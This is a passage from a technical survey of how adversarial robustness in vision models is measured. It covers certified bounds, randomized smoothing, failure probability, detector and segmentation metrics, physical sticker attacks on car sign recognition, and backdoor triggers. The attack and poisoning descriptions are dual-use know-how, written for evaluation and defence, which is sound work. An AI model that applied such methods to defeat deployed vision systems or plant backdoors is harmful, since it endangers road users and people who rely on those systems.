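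Which model ranks as the most robust depends on the column used. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones, uses the AutoAttack column and names a different CIFAR-10 model as the most robust, with 75.28%. That model is the WideResNet-94-16 with an add-on called MeanSparse. Its accuracy fell to 73.10% under an adapted attack that substitutes an approximate gradient where the true one is useless. The add-on had appeared to add 1.57 points, but the modified network's best known accuracy is 0.61 points below the original's. The same happened on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lists 44.78% for a MeanSparse model under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the adapted attack, compared with 42.66% for the original network.

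On ImageNet, where the standard L∞ budget is 4/255, the highest accuracy under AutoAttack that Bunzel lists is 62.12%, for a model with a clean accuracy of 78.80%. The 30 ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison average 46.69%. The top model also uses MeanSparse, so an adapted attack may well lower its accuracy, as it did on both CIFAR datasets. RobustBench measures ImageNet models on 5,000 images, which adds a sampling margin of about 1.3 points. The 62.12% is not necessarily the highest published figure, since researchers have been scaling up adversarial training, as in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), and there may be stronger models outside the leaderboard. It also can't be compared with the 73.71% on CIFAR-10, because the ImageNet budget is half as large and the models must choose among 1,000 classes instead of ten.

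Robust models still make more errors on ordinary images than non-robust models do. Bunzel reports that the best clean accuracy of any classifier is 99.50% on CIFAR-10 and 91.00% on ImageNet. The leading robust models score about 6 and 12 points lower, respectively. Part of the gap comes from differences in architecture. When Bunzel compared each robust model with a non-robust model of the same or a similar architecture, the average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

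## Certified bounds and failure probabilities

When every attack on an image fails, only a proof can show that the image is safe. A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget makes the model misclassify a particular image, and certified accuracy is the share of all test images that have one. True robust accuracy lies between two measurable figures:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

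Suppose a model still classifies five of ten images correctly after the strongest available attack. The tester then runs a verifier, a program that searches for proofs of robustness, on those five. It proves three safe and runs out of time on the other two, so true robust accuracy is between 30% and 50%. A better attack or a better verifier could narrow this range by settling one or both of the remaining images.

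Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give figures from which one can compute such a range for real networks. Kaulen trained several networks with a method meant to make proofs easier, and ran a leading verifier on 10,000 test images per network for up to 1,000 seconds each. Adding the timeouts to the certified accuracy gives the upper bound. For the four CIFAR-10 networks, the results were:

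| Network | L∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |

At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost 6 points lower, but its true robust accuracy could still be higher than the other network's. Certified accuracy measures how much the verifier could prove, so a network can score badly simply because it is hard to analyse.

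The networks with proofs at the larger budget also have much lower clean accuracy, about 57% compared with 93.68% for the RobustBench leader at 8/255. The leader's 73.71% accuracy under attack is an upper bound on its robust accuracy, while the 35% for the networks with proofs is a lower bound, so the two figures do not show that the leader is twice as robust.

### What "complete" means in formal verification

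A verifier takes a network, an image and a set of permitted changes, and checks whether any of those changes causes an error. Given enough time, a complete verifier always produces either a proof that none does or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" however long it runs.

A tiny network shows the difference. Let t be the change to one pixel, anywhere from −1 to 1. Two neurons compute h₁ = max(0, t) and h₂ = max(0, −t). The margin, which is the score of the true class minus that of its rival, is

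m = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂

The network is correct as long as m is positive. A simple incomplete method bounds each neuron separately. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so the method's lower bound on m is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, and it returns "unknown". But h₁ and h₂ can never both be 1, because t can't be positive and negative at once.

A complete method called branch and bound splits the query into cases. If t is at least 0, h₂ is 0, and if t is at most 0, h₁ is 0. In both cases m is at least 0.5, which proves the image safe. But each split can double the number of cases, so 30 undecided neurons could produce more than a billion. The best tools avoid most of the splits by computing tighter bounds on graphics processors.

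Eleven teams entered the 2026 competition, up from eight in the 2025 edition, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The following figures for 2026 show the share of queries that the most successful tool settled on each of four vision benchmarks:

| Task | Network parameters | Inputs that can vary | Queries | Settled |
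|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 89.0% |
| Indoor objects, camera movement | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 99.0% |
| Generated images of a car ahead | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 95.2% |

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The networks with up to 68 million parameters have only five inputs that can vary, and the indoor benchmark includes camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The largest network in the competition, VGG-16, had 138 million parameters, but some of its 18 queries let only a single pixel change. The competition also included two vision transformers, a newer type of network that is harder to verify. These had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and a budget of 1/255.

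The percentages in the table are not certified accuracies, because the benchmark designers left out CIFAR-100 images that a basic method could prove safe, and because a query can be settled by a counterexample. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 160 CIFAR-100 queries, 127 with proofs and 33 with counterexamples.

A certificate is also only as reliable as the software that produced it. The competition does not yet require tools to produce a proof that others can check, although Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal. One benchmark contains counterexamples that its designers planted and made hard to find. α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer on it, and another tool, NeuralSAT, gave eight.

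A verifier's completeness differs from test completeness. Suppose a tester runs a complete verifier on ten daylight photographs of road signs at an L∞ budget of 2/255, and the verifier settles all ten queries. The tester then knows whether any change within that budget defeats the model on those ten photographs. But the campaign has not covered photographs taken at night, signs with stickers or rotated signs.

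### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives certificates for networks too large for a complete verifier, by changing the classifier and accepting a small risk of error. The developer starts with an ordinary network, the base classifier, and builds a smoothed classifier around it. To certify an image, the tester proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a noise level σ (sigma), the standard deviation of the noise.
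2. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every pixel value.
3. Run the base classifier on all the copies. The label it gives most often is the output of the smoothed classifier.
4. From the count, compute a cautious lower estimate of pA, the probability that the base classifier gives this label to a noisy copy.
5. If the estimate is above one half, calculate the certified radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA).

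Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 because 99% of a bell curve lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 because half the curve lies below the mean. The smoothed classifier's label stays the same for every change to the input with an L2 size below R.

Suppose an attacker moves the image by a distance r, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The tester doesn't know which noisy copies the base classifier gets wrong, so the proof assumes the worst case, in which all the misclassified copies lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction of the attacker's move. That boundary is σ · Φ⁻¹(pA) from the original image. If r is smaller than that distance, more than half of the cloud is still on the correct side, and the majority label does not change.

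Suppose σ is 0.5, pixel values range from 0 to 1, and 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies receive the label "cat". A tester who accepts a 0.1% risk of overestimating pA can claim a lower bound of about 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.29 = 1.145. For a CIFAR-10 image, this radius covers every change of at most 5/255 per value, because the L2 size of such a change is at most 5/255 × √3,072 = 1.09. It does not cover every change within the usual L∞ limit of 8/255, which allows an L2 size of up to 1.74. If only 60,000 copies had received the label, the radius would be 0.12.

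The formula assumes that all remaining votes could go to a single rival class. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compares it with a version that also uses the runner-up's probability pB, R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)). With σ at 0.5, pA at 0.45 and pB at 0.15, the simple formula certifies nothing, while the longer one certifies a radius of 0.23.

More noise increases σ in the formula, but it also makes images harder to recognise, which lowers pA. In the experiments in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020), the average certified radius peaked at a σ somewhere between 0.5 and 1.

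These certificates are weaker than a verifier's proof because each has a small risk of overestimating pA. At 0.1% per image, a test on 10,000 images may overestimate it for about ten of them. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which must run the base network many times for each image, and not to the base network deployed alone.

### Why the average certified radius misleads

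Certified accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius above ε. Many papers summarize these results with the average certified radius (ACR), which is the mean radius over all test images, counting each misclassified image as 0. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using ACR.

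Part of Sun and colleagues' argument concerns a classifier that gives every image the same label. Noise never changes its output, so pA is 1 for every image and only the number of noisy copies limits the radius. With the usual 100,000 copies and a 0.1% risk, the largest certifiable radius is about 3.8σ. More copies raise this limit, and they prove that this classifier's ACR can exceed any value with enough copies.

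They compare this classifier with a far better one on a test with two equally common classes and σ at 1. The better classifier labels every image correctly, with a pA of 0.9. The ACRs depend on the number of noisy copies:

| Noisy copies per image | Constant classifier | Classifier with pA = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking by ACR changes twice as the number of copies grows, and above 200 copies the constant classifier always has the higher ACR. At 100,000 copies its ACR is about 1.9, half of 3.8, while the better classifier's ACR can never exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. Yet at a radius of 1, the better classifier has a certified accuracy of 100%, compared with 50% for the constant one.

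A reader who also saw the clean accuracy would spot the constant classifier immediately, but the bias towards easy images is harder to notice. Φ⁻¹ rises slowly around 0.5 and very steeply near 1. With σ at 1, raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3 to 3.0, as much as raising pA from 0 to 0.76 would.

Suppose a test set has two images, and the correct label has a pA of 0.99 on the first and 0.45 on the second. The second image is misclassified, so its radius is 0. Raising the first pA to 0.999 would add 0.38 to the ACR. Raising the second to 0.70 would correct an error but add only 0.26. A developer who wants a higher ACR therefore has an incentive to neglect the misclassified image.

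Sun and colleagues find signs that training methods have moved in this direction. On CIFAR-10, they compared newer methods that have a high ACR with plain training on noisy images. The newer methods produced more images with pA near 1 but also more with pA near 0, and their clean accuracy was lower. Sun and colleagues then modified the plain method to discard hard images during training, show easy ones more often and push the easy images' pA still closer to 1. The modified method achieved the highest ACR reported for CIFAR-10 at the time. This is strong evidence that ACR can rise without protection improving across the test set.

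The criticism applies only to the average, and the individual certificates are still valid. Certified accuracy at several stated radii is still informative, and Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of pA over the test images.

### Robustness scores without attacks or proofs

CLEVER, a score from 2018, estimates how far an image is from the nearest error by measuring how steeply the network's outputs change around it. Let g be the margin between the score of the current class and that of a target class. If g is 2 and can't fall by more than 4 per unit of distance, an attacker needs a change of at least 2/4 = 0.5. In general,

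safe distance = min(g / L, r₀)

where L is the steepest slope within a distance r₀ of the image. The formula gives a true lower bound if L is correct. For a large network nobody can compute L exactly, so CLEVER measures the slope at many random points and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the steepest one.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a step in front of a vulnerable network that rounds each pixel value to one of 255 levels. The rounding barely changes the image, but it makes the network's output change in steps, like a staircase, instead of smoothly. Almost every random point lies on a flat step, where the slope is 0, so CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust. The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions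 with sudden jumps, but Goodfellow showed that replacing the jumps with very steep ramps causes the same failure. He added that rounding errors inside a computer can have a similar effect without any warning to the user.

The developers of CLEVER replied in Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), *On Extensions of CLEVER*. They intend the score for testers with full access to the network, who can treat the rounding step as if it left the image unchanged when they compute slopes. Attackers use the same substitution to get past such defences. Weng and colleagues tried it on an ImageNet network, using 100 images and the runner-up class as the target:

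| Preprocessing | Average CLEVER score (L2) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.142 |
| Rounding to 3 bits per colour | 0.102 |
| JPEG compression | 0.115 |

Neither kind of preprocessing inflated the score. Attacks on the unprotected network needed an average change of 0.206, which is above the CLEVER score, as it should be. The reply resolves the staircase example only if the tester knows which step hides the slope. It does not remove the risk of an unnoticed failure, and the score is still an estimate.

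GREAT Score, from 2024, needs neither attacks nor slopes. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, an extension of it to separate classes, describe how it works. A generative model produces sample images, and the classifier assigns each a probability for every class. The score for one image is

√(π/2) · (probability of the true class − highest probability of any other class)

or 0 if the classifier is wrong. The final score is the average over the samples. With probabilities of 0.80 and 0.15, an image scores 1.253 × 0.65 = 0.81. Shah and colleagues describe this number as a certified lower bound on the L2 change needed to alter the label, and say that the method is about 2,000 times faster than attacking.

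That description needs a qualification, because the probabilities depend on the temperature, a setting that divides the raw class scores before the classifier converts them to probabilities. With the raw scores from the AutoAttack example, 5 for the true class and 3, 1 and 1 for the others, the same image scores 0.07, 0.92 and 1.25 at temperatures of 10, 1 and 0.01, although changing the temperature leaves the network exactly as vulnerable. At a low enough temperature, every correctly classified image scores close to the maximum of 1.25, even if an attack can cause a misclassification with a change of 0.2. The score can therefore be a guarantee only for classifiers whose slope is limited in some other way, for example by smoothing. The original method sets the temperature so that its ranking of models matches one from attacks, and using the score for quick rankings is safer than treating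 it as a guarantee.

### Failure probability

So far, a single harmful change within the budget has been enough to count an image as vulnerable. Failure probability instead measures how common harmful changes are. It is the chance that a perturbation drawn at random from a stated distribution causes an error:

failure probability = P(f(x + δ) ≠ y), with δ drawn from the distribution

Probabilistic robustness is 1 minus the failure probability. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes it as robustness to most perturbations rather than all.

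Suppose that Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per value, or about 2.5 brightness steps, makes a model misclassify a certain CIFAR-10 image once in a million random trials. A few thousand trials would probably miss the failure, but an attacker with access to the gradients may find it easily. If the boundary between the correct and the wrong label is flat, it lies Φ⁻¹(0.999999) = 4.75 standard deviations from the image, at an L2 distance of 0.0475. The random noise has a typical L2 size of 0.01 × √3,072 = 0.55, more than eleven times as large. It rarely causes an error because it is spread over 3,072 directions, and only the direction perpendicular to the boundary brings the image closer to the wrong label. An attacker can put the entire change in that direction.

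At an L2 budget of 0.05, this image counts as a failure for robust accuracy, yet its probabilistic robustness is 99.9999%. Both results are correct because robust accuracy depends on whether someone searching for an error can cause one, while failure probability measures how often errors occur without such a search. Even 99.9999% may be too low for some uses. A camera that records the same scene 30 times a second, with fresh noise in each frame, would produce an error about every nine hours.

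Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared the two measures on 229 models. The table gives their results for three CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, ResNet-18, under uniform noise of up to 0.03 (about 8/255) and up to 0.12 per value:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Failure probability, noise 0.03 | Failure probability, noise 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
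| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 2.36% | 52.93% |
| On images with uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 0.88% | 29.52% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 0.37% | 5.15% |

AutoAttack made the ordinary network misclassify every image, although random noise of up to 0.03 caused an error only 2.36% of the time. Training on noise reduced the failure probability but gave no protection against the attack. Adversarial training reduced the failure probability and also gave some protection against the attack. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that probabilistic robustness generally comes "for free" with adversarial training, and cautiously suggest there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve probabilistic robustness.

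The two measures have different denominators, however, which weakens that conclusion. PRBench computes failure probability over the images that a model classified correctly before the noise, but accuracy under attack over all images. Multiplying clean accuracy by probabilistic robustness puts the noise results on the same basis as the attack results, if images that were wrong before the noise count as wrong afterwards:

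| Training | Correct under noise 0.03, all images | Correct under noise 0.12, all images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| On images with uniform noise | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.5% | 79.5% |

The adversarially trained network is now the worst of the three under the weaker noise, because its low clean accuracy outweighs its stability. It is the best only under the stronger noise. For a camera with mild sensor noise and no attackers, the ordinary network would make fewer errors than the adversarially trained one.

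Averages also do not show how failures are distributed across images. Under the weaker noise, about 90% of the images that the ordinary network classified correctly had a failure probability of at most 1%. Most of the 2.36% average therefore comes from the other 10%, and a user whose images resemble those would see many more errors.

Work on separate training methods has continued. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, derive an upper limit on failure probability that can be simplified to

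failure probability ≤ average loss under noise / smallest loss at any error

When a classifier errs, it gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69. If the average loss under noise is 0.01, the failure probability is therefore at most 0.01/0.69, or 1.4%. One training method lowers this bound by giving less weight to the most extreme adversarial examples, and is reported to improve probabilistic robustness consistently. The bound is of little use for very rare failures, because showing that at most one perturbation in a million fails would require an average loss below 0.0000007.

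A failure probability also can't be interpreted without knowing which distribution the image changes were drawn from. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the ordinary network with the noise setting at 0.1, its failure probability was 38% for uniform noise, 56% for Gaussian noise and 57% for Laplace noise, which has more extreme values. None of these distributions describes fog or a dirty lens, so a tester who wants to know how often a model will fail in use first needs to find out how its images will change there.

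## Measures for object detectors, physical attacks and poisoned training data

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, whereas a classifier outputs one label per image, which is either right or wrong. An attack can make a detector miss one object, report another that isn't there and mislabel a third in the same photograph, so testers first have to decide which errors count as a success for the attacker.

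### Average precision and the missing pedestrian

A predicted box rarely fits an object exactly, so testers measure the fit by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A predicted box usually counts as a true positive (TP) if its label is right and its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. Any other predicted box is a false positive (FP), and an object without a matching box is a false negative (FN).

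precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

To compute average precision (AP), the tester sorts the boxes by confidence, works down the list and records precision and recall after each box. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean AP over all object classes. The usual measure of an attack is the drop in mAP from clean to attacked images.

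Suppose a test set contains 100 pedestrians. The detector finds 90 and gives every false alarm a lower confidence than any of those 90. Precision stays at 1 until recall reaches 0.9, so AP is 0.90. An attacker then hides one of the 90, a child directly in front of the car, and AP falls to 0.89. If the detector has ten classes and the other nine are unaffected, mAP falls by 0.1 percentage points.

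AP may not fall at all, because it depends on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. As *Fluently Lying* (2026) explains, the standard calculation includes boxes with a confidence as low as 0.001, while detectors in the widely used YOLO family discard boxes below 0.25 by default. If the attack lowers the confidence of the child's box from 0.9 to 0.1, and every false alarm scores below 0.1, AP remains 0.90 even though the detector in use no longer reports the child.

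The drop in mAP can also exaggerate an attack's severity. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and under attack the detector marks only the top 45 rows. The IoU is 1,800/4,000 = 0.45, so the pedestrian counts as missed and the box as a false alarm, although a car would probably still brake. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore propose a "practical attack success rate" (PASR) in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*. It counts an image as a success only if at least one pedestrian overlaps no predicted box.

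They printed no patches for the following comparison but pasted two digital ones onto pedestrians in photographs. T-SEA is an earlier patch design and P³A is their own. Both patches came from training on one detector, YOLO v4tiny, and the test was on another, YOLO v3:

| Patch | mAP under attack | Attack success rate per pedestrian | PASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 35.14% | 55.97% | 47.89% |
| P³A | 40.64% | 55.99% | 56.73% |

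T-SEA is the stronger attack by mAP, P³A is stronger by PASR, and the two are equal by the ordinary success rate. Cao and colleagues designed P³A with PASR in mind, which may explain part of its lead. PASR also has distortions. One missed pedestrian in a group of five makes the whole image a success, so PASR can exceed the rate per pedestrian, as it does for P³A. In a crowd, a neighbour's box may overlap a missed pedestrian, and PASR then counts the attack as a failure.

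### Hidden, invented and mislabelled objects

Counting missed objects and false alarms separately shows how an attack affected the detector. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), which concerns radar images, the detector missed 41.3% of all objects and raised 1.02 false alarms per image with the strongest patch. With an earlier patch, it missed 30.4% and raised 0.67 false alarms per image. The missed objects include any that the detector would have missed without an attack, so a reader also needs the miss rate on unattacked images.

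*Fluently Lying* measures how far a detector's accuracy can fall without a matching fall in the number of detections. It subtracts the share of detections that an attack removed from the share of mAP lost. In one result the difference was 63 percentage points, so the detector kept reporting many boxes after its accuracy had collapsed. An operator who watched only the number of detections could easily overlook such an attack.

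When an attack makes a detector report an object that does not exist, there is no true box to compare the detection with. *DisPatch* (2025) treats the printed patch as the object, so a high mAP means that the attack works. An untargeted attack succeeds if the detector reports any object there, and a targeted one only if it reports the class that the attacker chose. A mislabelling attack succeeds only if the original object disappears from the output and the attacker's chosen object appears. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) applies this test to products in shops without staff.

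### Loss of overlap in segmentation

A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel. Its IoU for a class is the number of pixels that belong to the class in both the true and predicted masks, divided by the number that belong to it in at least one. Mean IoU (mIoU) averages this over the classes.

Take a scan of 10,000 pixels with a tumour of 400. Before an attack, the model marks 360 tumour pixels correctly and 20 healthy ones wrongly. Under attack, it marks only 100 tumour pixels and no healthy ones:

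| | Pixel accuracy | Tumour IoU | Mean IoU, tumour and background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.4% | 360/420 = 85.7% | 92.5% |
| Attacked | 97.0% | 100/400 = 25.0% | 61.0% |

Pixel accuracy falls by only 2.4 points when the model no longer detects most of the tumour, because the background makes up 96% of the scan. Mean IoU shows the damage better, but a similar loss in one class would lower it by only about 3 points in a task with 20 classes. Guo and colleagues also list boundary accuracy as a segmentation measure. For a surgeon, a boundary error of a few pixels may matter more than overall overlap.

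### One frame, one approach, one outcome

In a physical attack, the attacker prints a pattern and sticks it on a sign or wears it. A passing car's camera records the pattern in many frames, from changing distances and angles. Suppose the camera records a stop sign in 100 frames, and a sticker makes the detector miss the sign in 90 of them. The attack's success rate is 90% per frame, but if the car needs to detect the sign in only one frame as it approaches, the attack has failed.

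In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues measured attack success per approach on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They reproduced three published attacks, RP₂, SIB and FTE, which use stickers to hide a sign from a detector. They had no access to the cars' software, so they computed each pattern on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and tested whether it also fooled the cars.

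Wang and colleagues used stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Of the four cars, one recognised both signs, one only stop signs and two only speed limit signs, which gives five pairs of car and sign. Three attacks, two public detectors and these five pairs made 30 combinations. Each was tested in three drives at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which is before passing a stop sign and on passing a speed limit sign. Without stickers, the cars displayed the signs every time.

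| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars | Success rate on the cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| All | 51.6% (mean) | 2 of 30 | 6.67% |

Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car, and both worked in all three drives. A low average can therefore hide the fact that a particular sticker reliably defeats one car. FTE had the best published figure and had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper, but it never worked in these tests.

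With only three drives per combination, an attack that works 60% of the time would still fail all three in about 6% of cases. The 84 failed drives together are much stronger evidence that these attacks rarely transfer, though they cover only low speeds and good light. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure is generous, because it counts all sales of five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four brands.

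### How a car's memory changes the measure

To find out why the attacks failed, Wang and colleagues placed a sign in view of each stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory after a minute and cleared it only once they had passed its position. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for at most three seconds.

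With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign must succeed at every moment when the car could memorise it. An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only once. Wang and colleagues turn this into two formulas. Let d be the distance at which the car normally detects the sign, v its speed and t the time it needs to memorise a sign. The car then has m = d/(v·t) chances to do so. If f₁ to fₙ are the success rates per frame on n equal stretches of the approach, then

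hiding success = (f₁ · f₂ · … · fₙ)^(m/n)

appearing success = 1 − ((1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − fₙ))^(m/n)

If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, a hiding attack that must work on all five stretches of an approach succeeds in 0.5⁵ = 3.1% of approaches, while an appearing attack that needs to work only once in five chances succeeds in 1 − 0.5⁵ = 96.9%.

One weak stretch can ruin a hiding attack. When the attacker had full access to the detector, RP₂ hid the stop sign in nearly every frame from 20 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 metres. Its average over six stretches was 56.8%. At 10 metres per second and with one second to memorise the sign, the formula gives 8.1%. Wang and colleagues averaged over several speeds and memory times:

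| Hiding attack, full access | Success per frame | Calculated success per approach |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The new measure can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. SIB's hiding attack was about three times as successful as its appearing attack when measured per frame, but the appearing attack was more successful when measured per approach, at 87.6% against 45.1%.

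These figures come from public detectors and a formula that treats the stretches as independent. On a real drive, the same light and print affect all of them, so an attack that works on one stretch is more likely to work on the next. In that case, the formula underestimates the success of hiding attacks and overestimates the success of appearing attacks.

Memory also can't fully explain the low success rate on the cars, although Wang and colleagues call it a potential major factor. All six combinations tried on the car without this memory failed, and the only car that any attack fooled had it.

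### From a wrong detection to an accident

A self-driving car can fail to detect a sign without having an accident. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) proposed including the car's tracking, planning and control in the test and judging attacks by end results such as the collision rate. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), earlier research found that attacks that cause more than 70% misdetection can still have no effect on the complete vehicle.

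*Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on four planners, networks that choose a car's path. On one recorded drive, a patch optimised to cause collisions had a 100% success rate on all four, but the largest increase in the collision rate was from 16.7% to 33.3%. A patch with a random texture also had a 100% success rate on one planner, but did not change the collision rate on any of them. Without this control, a reader might have taken a 100% success rate as evidence of a dangerous attack.

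Controls matter just as much in Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*. They hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia and put it on pedestrians' T-shirts in a driving simulator. An attack succeeded if the car stopped completely because it reported a stop sign. With one pedestrian standing at the roadside, the driving software reported 18.2 stop signs per run, up from 10.1 with a plain shirt, but the car never stopped. Two pedestrians who each wore half the picture and walked alongside the car produced these results:

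| Picture on the two shirts | Full stops in 10 runs |
|---|---|
| Camellia with the hidden pattern | 5 |
| Ordinary camellia | 3 |
| None | 1 |

The car never stopped with one pedestrian or with two standing still. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives p = 0.03 for 5 stops against 0, so the second pedestrian and the walking probably mattered. For 5 stops against 3 it gives p = 0.65, so the ordinary flower may work as well as the attack. However, on the detector used to design the pattern, the success rate was 32.57% with the pattern and 0.66% without it.

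The outcome also depends on safety devices separate from the vision model. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) simulated attacks on OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program, together with a human driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds. They tested emergency braking in three states: switched off, using the same corrupted distance estimate, and using an independent sensor. They found the independent sensor critical, and highly alert drivers prevented notably more of the accidents in which the car leaves its lane. A collision rate therefore applies only to one vehicle with one set of safety devices, and has to be measured again if another manufacturer installs the same vision model.

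### Backdoors and other poisoned training data

Some poisoning attacks damage a model's performance on all images. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning and note that it can usually be detected from ordinary accuracy figures. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a few chosen images. If it makes the model misclassify one more image in a test set of 10,000, accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points, so the tester has to check the model's output on the chosen images specifically.

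To measure a backdoor's success rate, testers add the trigger to test images and calculate the share that the model gives the attacker's label. They should leave out images whose true class is the attacker's label. Otherwise, with ten equally common classes, a perfect classifier that ignores the trigger would appear to have a backdoor success rate of 10%.

Success on triggered images means little without accuracy on clean ones, as three imaginary classifiers show:

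| Classifier | Accuracy on clean images | Triggered images given the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 94% | 1% |
| Backdoored | 93% | 98% |
| Outputs the attacker's label for every image | 10% | 100% |

Nobody would deploy the third classifier, even though it has the most successful backdoor by the last column alone. The second is dangerous because its clean accuracy looks normal. The first is a control, needed because a large or striking trigger might cause errors even in an unpoisoned model.

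For detectors, *BadDet+* (2026) reports the success rate on triggered objects and mAP on clean images. It places the trigger on one object at a time, so a change to one object can't affect the result for another. For backdoors that change labels, it adds a "true detection rate". This is useful because a detector can put two boxes on the same object, one with the attacker's label and one with the correct label.

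A tester must know the trigger to measure any of these success rates. Vassilev and colleagues mention attacks on face recognition that used sunglasses and earrings as triggers. A tester who tried only white squares on a model poisoned this way would measure a success rate near zero.

### Mean corruption error

Mean corruption error (mCE) summarises how well a classifier copes with ordinary damage to images, such as fog, blur and sensor noise. The standard version, from the ImageNet-C benchmark of 2019, applies 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths each. For each kind, the tester adds up the model's error rates over the five strengths and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. The mCE is the average of the 15 ratios:

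CE for corruption c = (sum of the model's error rates) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates)

Suppose the model's error rates under fog add up to 200 points and AlexNet's add up to 400. Under motion blur, the totals are 240 for the model and 300 for AlexNet. Dividing the model's totals by AlexNet's gives 50% and 80%, and the mean over these two corruptions is 65%. Lower is better, and a model that does worse than AlexNet scores above 100%.

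The mCE does not measure resistance to an attacker because its corruptions were not chosen to exploit the weaknesses of the model under test. The CIFAR-10 network trained on random noise in the previous section made few errors under mild noise, but AutoAttack defeated it on every image. An average is also the wrong summary when there is an attacker. In the example, an attacker able to use either fog or motion blur would choose whichever caused more errors, and the 65% average does not measure that worst case. A tester who expects both bad weather and attackers needs separate results for each.

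### When the model answers in text

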